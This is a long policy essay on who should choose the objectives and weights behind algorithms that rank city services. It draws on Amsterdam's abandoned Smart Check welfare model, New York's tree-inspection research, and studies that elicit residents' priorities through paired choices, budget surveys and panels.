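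The parks department reported nothing for the city's yearly list of algorithmic tools, so the list doesn't fill this gap for trees. Department staff rank thousands of requests using categories and judgment. A rule that covers only algorithms will miss any objective people apply by hand.

The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Netherlands' public register of government algorithms, covers a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The entry describes the model's purpose, the kinds of data it used and the steps at which staff reviewed its advice, but doesn't give its weights. Journalists got the model itself through a public records request. European data protection law also covers systems like this one because they process applicants' personal data, as Leiden University's *Roadmap Informatierechten bij profilering* (2025) explains. A ranking of potholes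 uses hardly any personal data, so that law would probably be little help to someone who wants to know why their street is last.

A city could publish its objective on one page with the weights, the date and the name of whoever approved them. Oakland's paving formula would fit on one line. Some residents would probably game published weights by reporting every tree problem as a hazard, but they can already do that once they see which category gets the fastest service, and an inspector can correct the category on arrival.

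### Six candidates

The table gives rough judgments about six groups that could choose the objective in a typical US city.

| Who chooses | How fast they could change a weight | Who can remove them | Who could capture the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | An afternoon | Their managers | Vendors, or the department that asked for the model |
| Agency managers | Weeks | The mayor or city manager | The departments they measure |
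| Inspectors | Immediately, each on their own | Their managers, but rarely over this | Owners they meet often |
| Elected council | Months or years | Voters | Well-organized neighborhoods and industries |
| A residents' panel | Months | Often the officials who appointed it | Groups with time to attend |
| Courts | Years | Almost nobody | Whoever can afford to sue |

Technical staff understand best what a weight will do. Liu and Garg could show how much the weights affect the efficiency lost by making New York's tree inspections more equitable, which no council member could have worked out alone. But this knowledge doesn't settle how many lifted slabs are as bad as one cracked limb. Analysts can offer a menu of policies and let somebody else pick, which is an improvement, but whoever writes the menu still has a lot of influence. Liu and Garg's menu compared boroughs, so nobody picking from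 it could have chosen equal service between smaller areas.

Agency managers know what their crews can do, and they have to deal with the results. But they will also be judged by the objective, which gives them a reason to prefer an easy one. Houston guards against this by requiring someone outside the department to approve any change to a deadline. That person works for the mayor, however, who may also want the department to score well.

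New York's tree inspectors worked in a better order than the published deadlines implied, which gives some support to letting inspectors set the objective. In Boston, though, inspectors' own picks turned up fewer violations than a simple average of past results did. Different inspectors may also have different objectives, in which case a resident's service depends on who covers the street. Facts about a case should be kept separate from the choice of goals. An inspector who sees that a limb has split further should be able to move it up the list and record the reason, without also deciding how much limbs matter compared with sidewalks.

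An elected council has the best claim to choose the goals, because the weights determine who gets a public service and voters can remove council members. The main worry is that councils respond to whoever is organized. Johnson and Zhang, cited by Wang and colleagues, argue that interest groups may get a favored category, such as veterans, added to the rules of a government program. Council members can also work out which districts gain from any formula, and Flint's mayor had crews digging in every ward partly to keep council members satisfied.

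It is easier to see who gains when council members vote on a formula than when they privately request particular streets. Once Oakland's council members voted on one formula instead of recommending individual streets, anyone with the report could calculate who gained.

Residents who depend on a service may see waiting for it differently from everyone else. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the US and Britain about using AI that would decide welfare claims faster but wrongly reject more of them. In a representative US sample, people would on average accept about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. People who received benefits were less willing to use the AI, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. In a third experiment, where people chose between pairs of AI programs, recipients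 put about half as much weight on speed as other people did, even though they are the ones waiting for the money.

In the British experiment, people who didn't receive benefits also overestimated recipients' willingness to use the AI by 4.2 points, even though they could earn money for accurate guesses. Recipients' guesses about everyone else were off by only 0.9 points, which could be chance. These gaps are modest, the choices were hypothetical, and the experiment concerned welfare claims rather than city services. Still, a city that averages the views of all its residents will mostly hear from people who don't use the service, and they may not know what its users want.

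A panel of the people affected would avoid that problem, but its members are usually people with time for meetings, and nobody elects them. Officials may also use public engagement for their own ends. New York created an Office of Mass Engagement in January 2026 to build feedback between residents and City Hall. Tang (2026), in *AI to Amplify Civic Participation*, writes that so far it has mainly organized people behind the mayor's priorities. A panel can still tell officials things they would not otherwise learn, so it is worth consulting one early even if it doesn't have the final vote.

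Local politics has less influence over courts than over any other group, so courts can protect people who are always outvoted. But they are slow, and they rule only on disputes that somebody brings. In Flint, for example, an environmental group with lawyers had a large say in which homes came first. Judges are better suited to enforcing a minimum than to balancing one neighborhood's sidewalks against another's trees. The Flint judge enforced a minimum by ruling that a low predicted chance of lead could delay a home's dig but not cancel it.

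People will keep disagreeing about how much danger, speed and equity should count, so a city needs to choose the weights in a way that the people who lose can regard as fair. The most defensible arrangement is probably for the council to vote on the goals, the main weights and a minimum level of service, after staff publish how several options would affect each neighborhood. Managers could then change the weights within set limits, for example after a storm, and report the change.

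One practical objection is that Houston has more than 200 types of request and no council can debate them all. The council could instead vote on a few levels of urgency, perhaps four, and let managers sort the request types into them. The managers would still make some policy as they sorted, but the council could check 200 types in four groups much more easily than 200 separate deadlines.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

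Amsterdam involved nearly everyone on that list in designing a model for its welfare office, but it told its elected council very late. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes an investigation of the project by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding wrongdoing. It also wanted to avoid repeating a national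 scandal in which the government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Leaving out a characteristic doesn't guarantee equal results, so the city also had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version of the model under four definitions:

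| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who didn't need investigating | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants the model flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Chance of a flag for someone who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the second. If the true rate of problems differs between two groups, closing the gap on one measure will generally leave or widen a gap on another. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That choice is reasonable, but it is also political, and the elected council never voted on it.

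### What the welfare recipients objected to

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, did not. Officials first presented the plan to the council in the fall of 2021. After its members objected, the designers used fewer variables and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it then stopped taking part.

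The project's manager, Paul de Koning, thought the group would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in it about the benefits system. That may be true, but the argument in the letter doesn't depend on emotion. The recipients objected to the goal itself, so making the selection fair, as the designers were trying to do, wouldn't have answered them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, later suggested searching instead for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A model for that purpose could use much the same kind of data and would face far less opposition from recipients.

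The city went ahead. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, later described the Participation Council as having "provided valuable input" on the design, without mentioning that the council had called on the city to stop.

### What the pilot found

In May 2022, before the pilot, staff tested the model on recent applications without consequences for the applicants. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The designers then changed how much each past case counted in training, which nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between full-time parents and other people grew.

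A pilot in mid-2023 ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than the old process did, although the aim had been to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that needed a closer look. Its bias had also reversed, so that it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

The model flagged too many people, probably because its cutoff score was too low. More than half of the cases in its training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the cutoff would have been easy, but it might not have fixed the bias, which neither the city nor the journalists could fully explain.

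The elected council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it. In November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing if another pilot had shown enormous bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

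If the recipients had had a veto in March 2022, the city would have saved part of that money, and nobody would have faced an investigation because of the model. But the city might never have measured the bias of its own caseworkers, who went back to screening applications after the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city has promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, told the reporters that the group had always said the old process was discriminatory too.

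A different outcome would probably have required an earlier vote rather than a better test. Testing protected applicants reasonably well, because it led the city to stop. But it began only after officials had decided what the model was for. IJmker has argued that questions such as when profiling is justified are political and can't be reduced to "a checkbox".

The register entry lists Smart Check as out of use, but a version last changed in September 2025 still included the claims that the model treats most groups more equally than staff do and chooses cases better. Two months after the pilot ended, the city abolished the Participation Council. The City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) attributes this to an evaluation that found the system wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check.

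A new advisory council followed in 2025. Under the City of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city's executive appoints the council's 6 to 12 members, and former members of the old body can't join. The council can comment on plans without being asked, and the executive has to consider any advice that arrives on time, but the council can't stop a project.

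### Should a city optimize at all?

Wang and colleagues go further than the recipients did. They argue that a whole class of systems should count as illegitimate until the developers show otherwise. These systems, which they call *predictive optimization*, use machine learning to predict something about a person's future, and a decision about that person is then based on the prediction. They chose eight consequential examples, including ImpactPro and a tool that courts use before trial, and checked each for seven flaws. The flaws include predicting the wrong target, training data that don't match the people the system is used on, and decisions that people can't effectively challenge. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every example.

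The evidence is uneven. For a life insurance program, all of it was partial or circumstantial, and the researchers picked their eight examples for their importance, so these may not represent other systems. The evidence better supports requiring developers to prove their claims than assuming that every such system fails. More capable software may have weakened some of the objections since 2023, especially those about accuracy, but even perfectly predicted costs would be a poor measure of how sick people are.

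Most city queues fall outside the definition, because ranking trees, streets or neighborhoods isn't a decision about a person. Wang and colleagues also ask for more justification when a government makes the decision, when people can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when the system imposes a burden instead of giving a benefit. By those standards, a score that leads to citations for homeowners in Dallas needs a much stronger defense than one used to schedule tree inspections.

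Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked the reporters in Amsterdam why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. The question is fair, because the caseworkers were biased and nobody had systematically tried to correct their bias. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. The case for using one therefore depends on how good the alternatives are, and cities have at least three.

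One option is to use broad categories. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, the United States gave priority to groups such as health workers, older people and people with weak immune systems, instead of ranking individuals by their predicted risk of death. Health workers went early partly because they were at risk and partly because people thought they deserved it, and a risk score would leave out the second reason. People could understand the rules, argue about them and guess roughly when their turn would come.

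Categories are cruder than scores, and organized groups can lobby to be included in them. A city can make categories less crude by using predictions to set their boundaries. New York already does something similar for tree repairs, using four risk levels that residents can look up.

Another option is to guarantee each kind of report a minimum share of visits. Suppose 60 hazard reports and 60 ordinary ones come in each week, and inspectors can make 100 visits. If hazards always go first, inspectors see all of the hazards and 67% of the ordinary reports (40 of 60). If the city guarantees visits to at least 80% of each kind, inspectors see 48 ordinary reports and 52 hazards, so 8 hazards a week go without a visit. A 90% guarantee would take 108 visits, more than inspectors can make.

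The guarantee protects people whose problems always rank low, but it involves tradeoffs, and choosing 80% is a decision about how much ordinary reports matter. A council member who has never heard of an objective function can understand the guarantee and vote on it. Houston's weaker version lets residents ask for priority once a request is overdue, but they have to call again to get it, so it mostly helps people who keep calling.

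The last alternative is a lottery among cases too similar to rank. Wang and colleagues suggest drawing at random from everyone who meets a minimum standard, because small differences in predicted scores are often meaningless. Suppose 300 buildings have predicted chances of a violation spread evenly between 9% and 11%, and the city can visit 100 of them. Even if the predictions were perfect, visiting the top 100 would find less than one more violation, on average, than visiting 100 chosen at random. The lottery would also give every owner the same chance of a visit, and the city could use the results to check the scores.

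For reports from residents, order of arrival is usually better than a lottery. In the earlier example of one inspector with two kinds of report, choosing the next report at random would leave the average wait unchanged but raise its standard deviation from about 1 week to 1.6. A lottery makes more sense where the city has no arrival date, or where the date mostly reflects who knows how to apply early. A lottery is a bad way to choose between a cracked limb and a lifted slab, because the city already knows which is more dangerous.

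## Can residents' priorities be turned into weights?

A council that votes on weights may want to know which ones residents would choose, but few people think in weights. If a city asks how important danger, speed and fairness are, most people will probably say all three are very important. Even someone who says danger matters twice as much as waiting hasn't told the city how many days of waiting are as bad as one point on the inspectors' danger scale, and the software needs that number. Researchers usually get it indirectly, by asking people to choose between concrete outcomes and working out which weights would explain their choices.

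### Choosing between pairs

Suppose a resident is asked which of two tree reports the city should handle first. One is a limb rated 8 for danger that has waited 5 days, and the other is a lifted slab rated 4 that has waited 45 days. A resident who picks the limb puts 4 points of danger ahead of 40 days of waiting, so one point must be worth more than 10 days. If they would switch to the slab once it had waited 85 days, a point is worth less than 20 days. A few more questions would narrow the range.

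Real people aren't that consistent. The Thurstone-Mosteller model, which researchers often use for this, allows for it by giving each option a score, the weighted sum of its features, and assuming that a person's impression of the option varies around that score in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The chance that the person picks A over B is then

Φ[(score of A − score of B) ÷ (σ√2)]

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. Two equal scores give a 50% chance, and a gap of σ√2 gives 84%. A computer searches for the weights that best fit all the person's answers.

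*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) used this model with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors such as grocery stores to organizations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers faced a choice much like a city's, since a short drive saves volunteers time but the neediest pantry may be far away. Mostly for convenience, they were sending 70% of the donations to 20% of the recipient organizations.

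The researchers recruited 23 participants from among the nonprofit's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organizations should get a donation, based on eight factors such as travel time, the neighborhood's poverty rate and the weeks since the last delivery. Participants who continued also wrote a scoring rule by hand. The researchers then gave them 50 new pairs to test whether that rule or a model fitted to their earlier answers better predicted their choices. Across the 14 people with results for both, the fitted models matched an average of 83% of the answers and the handwritten rules 78%. When participants compared the two without knowing which was which, 10 of 15 chose the fitted model. For one volunteer, however, the fitted model matched only 56% of the answers, close to the 50% expected by chance, while the handwritten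 rule matched 80%.

The way the researchers asked also changed the answers. One staff member gave a lot of weight to travel time when choosing between pairs, which reminded her of her daily work, but her handwritten rule favored poverty and income. She eventually chose the fitted model, which she found more practical. Both sets of priorities were arguably real, and a city that used only one method would have missed the other.

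Each person's model then ranked the possible recipients of every donation. These rankings were counted as votes using the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher it appears on each list. Participants also decided how to divide voting power among the groups, on average giving 46% to staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each had about five times as much voting power as each recipient organization.

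The researchers tried the result on 1,760 past donations:

| | Dispatchers' choices | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the less-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

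The algorithm did better on every row, but this was a simulation, and it's unclear how much of the gain came from involving so many people. Dispatchers tended to pick organizations they remembered, so almost any sensible computer rule might have beaten them. A fairer test would have compared the algorithm with one built from the staff's answers alone.

The exercise also let the staff check their assumption that volunteers cared most about short drives. *WeBuildAI* reports that some volunteers gave the recipients' needs as much weight. One employee explained the mistake: "I think you end up hearing from the people who care." A city that infers residents' priorities from complaints has the same problem.

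### Choosing between budgets

A question about two trees or two pantries leaves out the rest of the list. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, asked about whole budgets instead. They worked with GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food stamps and finds applicants through Google ads. In San Diego County, about 23% of adults in poverty mainly speak Spanish, but only about 7% of the applicants who came through the ads did. Spanish speakers cost more to reach, so including more of them means fewer applicants in total. The researchers ran ad experiments to find out what a daily budget of roughly $400 would buy:

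| Share of budget for English ads | English-speaking applicants | Spanish-speaking applicants | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| 80% | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| About 58% (matches the 23%) | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| 0% | 7 | 13 | 20 |

The middle rows are mixtures of the two extremes. Matching the 23% would therefore mean about a fifth fewer applicants overall.

The survey had 1,532 eligible respondents, all Democrats or Republicans. Each saw six ways to spend the budget and chose between every possible pair. After adjusting the sample to resemble the US population, Koenecke and colleagues estimated that, at the costs in the table, 27% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans preferred the option with the most applicants. GetCalFresh then changed its ad spending to raise the share of Spanish speakers to about 23%.

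The same people answered differently when the question was about individuals. Most respondents in both parties chose to recruit six English speakers rather than one Spanish speaker. Six was too many, because in the table each extra Spanish speaker means about three fewer English speakers. But most people also chose the English speakers when a different version of the question offered three instead of six.

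The most likely explanation is that people don't attach a fixed value to each applicant. Anyone who did would always choose one end of the table, because the trade-off between the two groups is the same throughout, but many respondents chose something in between. A single weight per person can't represent their preferences, which require an objective that also penalizes a gap between groups, as Liu and Garg's does for New York's boroughs.

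Some answers may also reflect something other than a view about efficiency. In two made-up versions of the survey, English speakers were the more expensive group to reach. Republicans were still the most likely to favor recruiting as many English speakers as possible, even though that meant the fewest applicants. A city that fitted weights to answers like these could build a preference for one group into its ranking and label that preference efficiency.

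Surveys that let people rate each goal separately don't make them choose between goals. For *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs*, Meier, Davis and Xu (2023) described an invented US school district to about 1,600 people. They randomly varied its overall test scores, its low-income students' scores and its spending per student, each by about 6% up or down. Higher overall scores raised people's comfort with sending a child there by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, and higher scores among low-income students raised it by 0.21 points. Spending made no detectable difference.

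Meier and colleagues also found that the credit people gave for one result didn't depend on the others. They concluded that the public is unwilling to trade effectiveness for equity, although nobody in the experiment had to give anything up. Respondents could reward a district for both good scores and equal scores, whereas an inspector who visits one neighborhood can't be in another. A second experiment, with about 870 people, replaced low-income students with African American students. Better scores for the disadvantaged group raised the district's effectiveness rating by 0.17 standard deviations when the group was African American students, compared with 0.26 when it was low-income students. A city might get different weights for the same neighborhood depending on whether it describes the people there by income or by race.

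### Deciding together

Panel members, unlike survey respondents, can object to the options and change one another's minds. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a workshop for dividing a budget among 30 proposed projects. Each participant first reviews all the proposals alone. The group then decides how much weight to give its shared values relative to individual votes, using sliders to see which projects each setting would fund. Afterward, each participant gets a receipt showing how the algorithm spent their share of a virtual budget.

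That lets the people who chose the weights see them, which few city rankings do. A city could run something similar for inspections, giving a panel 30 real requests and enough visits for 10. But the panel would be small and confident speakers could sway it, so its weights would be a poor estimate of what the whole city thinks.

Panels can also reach conclusions that survey questions don't allow for, as the welfare recipients in Amsterdam did when they rejected the city's model outright. But *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of repeated consultations that produce no visible results.

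### How New York's trees got their weights

The weights in Liu and Garg's study of New York's tree inspections came from conversations with the parks department, not from residents. The obvious source was the danger ratings that inspectors give to trees they visit. But the averages barely differed between most categories, and the staff thought the real differences were much larger. After consulting them, Liu and Garg assigned the weights in the last column:

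| Category | Average danger rating (lowest to highest borough) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 6.8 to 7.4 | 10 |
| Illegal tree damage | 5.2 to 6.7 | 8 |
| Tree removal | 5.9 to 7.2 | 8 |
| Other | 6.2 to 7.8 | 6 |
| Pruning | 5.4 to 7.2 | 4 |
| Roots and sidewalks | 4.2 to 5.3 | 4 |

The weights don't always follow the order of the inspectors' ratings. Inspectors rated pruning requests as more dangerous than illegal damage in four of the five boroughs, but pruning has half the weight of illegal damage. One possible reason is that inspectors rate only the trees they visit. If they visit only for the most worrying pruning requests, the average rating makes pruning requests in general look more dangerous than they are. Staff may also have considered factors besides danger, such as the need to catch whoever damaged the tree.

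The researchers presented slides to the department in March and September 2024, and shared a spreadsheet of its past delays by borough and category. They found that formulas didn't get them far. The staff were better at judging the budgets a formula would lead to, so the researchers showed them the results of different objectives and used the reactions to correct the objective. The following figures, from the 2019 simulation, are the kind of result a manager can react to:

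| Borough | Share of requests | Share of inspections, 2019 | Most efficient policy | Most equitable policy | Balanced policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Bronx | 10.0% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 11.1% | 9.2% |
| Brooklyn | 29.9% | 29.5% | 32.2% | 34.2% | 31.0% |
| Manhattan | 7.3% | 7.2% | 7.5% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| Queens | 40.0% | 39.6% | 38.0% | 35.4% | 38.6% |
| Staten Island | 12.8% | 12.1% | 13.0% | 11.1% | 12.1% |

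Few managers could say whether pruning should have a weight of 4 or 5, but anyone who runs the Bronx office can see that the balanced policy would cut its inspections by about a fifth, and can explain what would go wrong.

People tend to approve of results that look familiar, so if staff using this method keep adjusting the weights until the budget looks right, the city may end up with a mathematical justification for roughly what it was already doing. That didn't happen in New York, where the simulated policies differed a good deal from past practice. But the weights still represent the department's judgment, and the price of equity in the study depends heavily on them.

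### Schedules, maps and language models

San Francisco's school district used a similar back-and-forth to change its school start times. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, by Delarue, Lian and Martin, describes a system that let officials react to possible schedules and get new ones. Lian calls the problem a chicken-and-egg dilemma because officials know the goals but can't compute a schedule, while researchers can compute one but don't know the goals. The district changed start times at all 133 of its schools in 2021, according to *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research.

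Boston had a worse experience. Lee and colleagues report that the city dropped its start-time software after a public backlash, because the developers had tried to reduce racial disparities without considering other things that mattered to residents. Two cities are too few to show that the back-and-forth made the difference. But the contrast fits the argument in *Balancing Optimality and Diversity* (2024) that schedules with similar scores can differ in ways that matter to parents, and that some of what people care about becomes clear only when they compare real alternatives.

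Researchers are now adding language models to this process. Georgia Tech's *Optimization Meets Participation*, about drawing school zones in San Francisco, points out that planners usually ask for people's preferences before showing them any workable map. It adds that often no map can meet every demand, so people have to decide which to relax. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) tests language-model assistants that turn a person's comments on a schedule into changes to the optimization. In one test problem, each of 10 schools can start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, and the objective balances bus costs against disruption.

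Such an assistant could let many more people take part, because they wouldn't need to know what a weight is. But it also has to interpret what they say. A parent who says that 7:50 is too early might be worried about a dark walk to the bus stop or about their own shift at work, and each worry needs a different change. If the assistant guesses which one the parent means, it is setting part of the objective. It should therefore show the parent the change it made and the resulting schedule.

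A bolder idea is to have a model answer on residents' behalf. The fitted models in Pittsburgh, which weren't language models, did this and got about one answer in six wrong. They also had the advantage that each was fitted to one person's own answers to questions about the same eight factors. A city could test a language model the same way, by checking its predictions against answers that real residents had given and the model hadn't seen. It should report the results for each group separately, because a good average can hide poor predictions for a small group. All the participants in Pittsburgh said that being included made the algorithm seem fairer, and residents would have no reason to feel that way if a model answered for them, however accurately.

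### Three groups, three goals

Once a city knows what different people want, it has to combine their answers. Suppose three groups of equal size each divide 100 points among three goals:

| | Speed | Risk | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Parents | 20 | 65 | 15 |
| Residents of neglected blocks | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| **Average** | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| **Median** | 20 | 35 | 25 |

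Any of the three goals can come first, depending on how the city combines the groups' priorities. Averaging the points puts equity first, then risk, then speed. Having the groups vote on each pair of goals reverses that order. Speed beats risk because homeowners and residents of neglected blocks prefer it, and speed and risk each beat equity because homeowners and parents prefer them. The Borda rule gives the same order as the votes, with 4 points for speed, 3 for risk and 2 for equity. The median puts risk first.

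Averaging takes account of how strongly people feel, so equity's 80 points count heavily, but it also rewards exaggeration. If the parents claimed 90 points for risk, 6 for speed and 4 for equity, risk's average would rise to 43 and equity's would fall to 36, putting risk ahead. The votes and the medians would still give the same rankings as before. But voting doesn't measure strength of feeling, so the residents of neglected blocks would lose to the same two groups every time.

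Averaging doesn't reliably protect them either. If they were a tenth of the population and the other two groups split the rest equally, equity's average would fall to 26, the lowest of the three. The city could instead use each group's ranking to choose a share of the visits, say 30 out of 90 for each of three equal groups, so that no group loses every time. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) pursues a related idea, a simple ranking rule that is proportional over a sequence of decisions.

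No formula can determine which minorities deserve this protection, because everyone belongs to a minority if the city divides people finely enough. Residents of neglected blocks have a strong claim because their service has been worse. People who want the city to favor English speakers are also a minority, but a city would be right to give that preference no weight. The two cases differ in the reasons for the preferences, which the points don't record.

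### Who to ask, and when to ask again

Whom researchers ask can matter as much as how they ask. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, for example, welfare recipients put less weight on speed than other people did. The Pittsburgh study didn't include the people who ate the food, because the nonprofit had no contact details for them and the researchers reasoned that these recipients knew little about how the deliveries worked. Staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them instead. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to relying on volunteers who answered an email. Koenecke and colleagues didn't translate their survey into Spanish and lacked the money to survey food stamp recipients specifically.

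A city could recruit more carefully, but it would still have to decide whether to ask all residents about sidewalks, or only people who walk a lot, or those on the worst blocks. If it let people settle that themselves, it would first have to choose which people. The Pittsburgh participants gave the staff 46% of the votes, but the staff were among those deciding, and the clients had no say.

Answers can also change with time. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), researchers asked the same people the same questions about which patient should receive a kidney, in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of the questions. They warn that unstable answers could leave an AI tool with values its users don't hold. But some changes are improvements. One of the Pittsburgh volunteers had sometimes favored large organizations and sometimes small ones, then realized while writing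 a rule that size shouldn't matter. Thirteen participants chose to answer another 50 to 100 questions after writing their rules.

It is sensible to ask each person more than once before fitting weights, and to treat differences between that person's answers as a measure of uncertainty. When to ask the whole city again is less clear. Priorities may shift after a bad storm, but a city that reacts at once will keep moving its inspectors around. A reasonable time is when the city next revises its staffing, because new answers can change little before then. For New York's inspectors, that may be years away.
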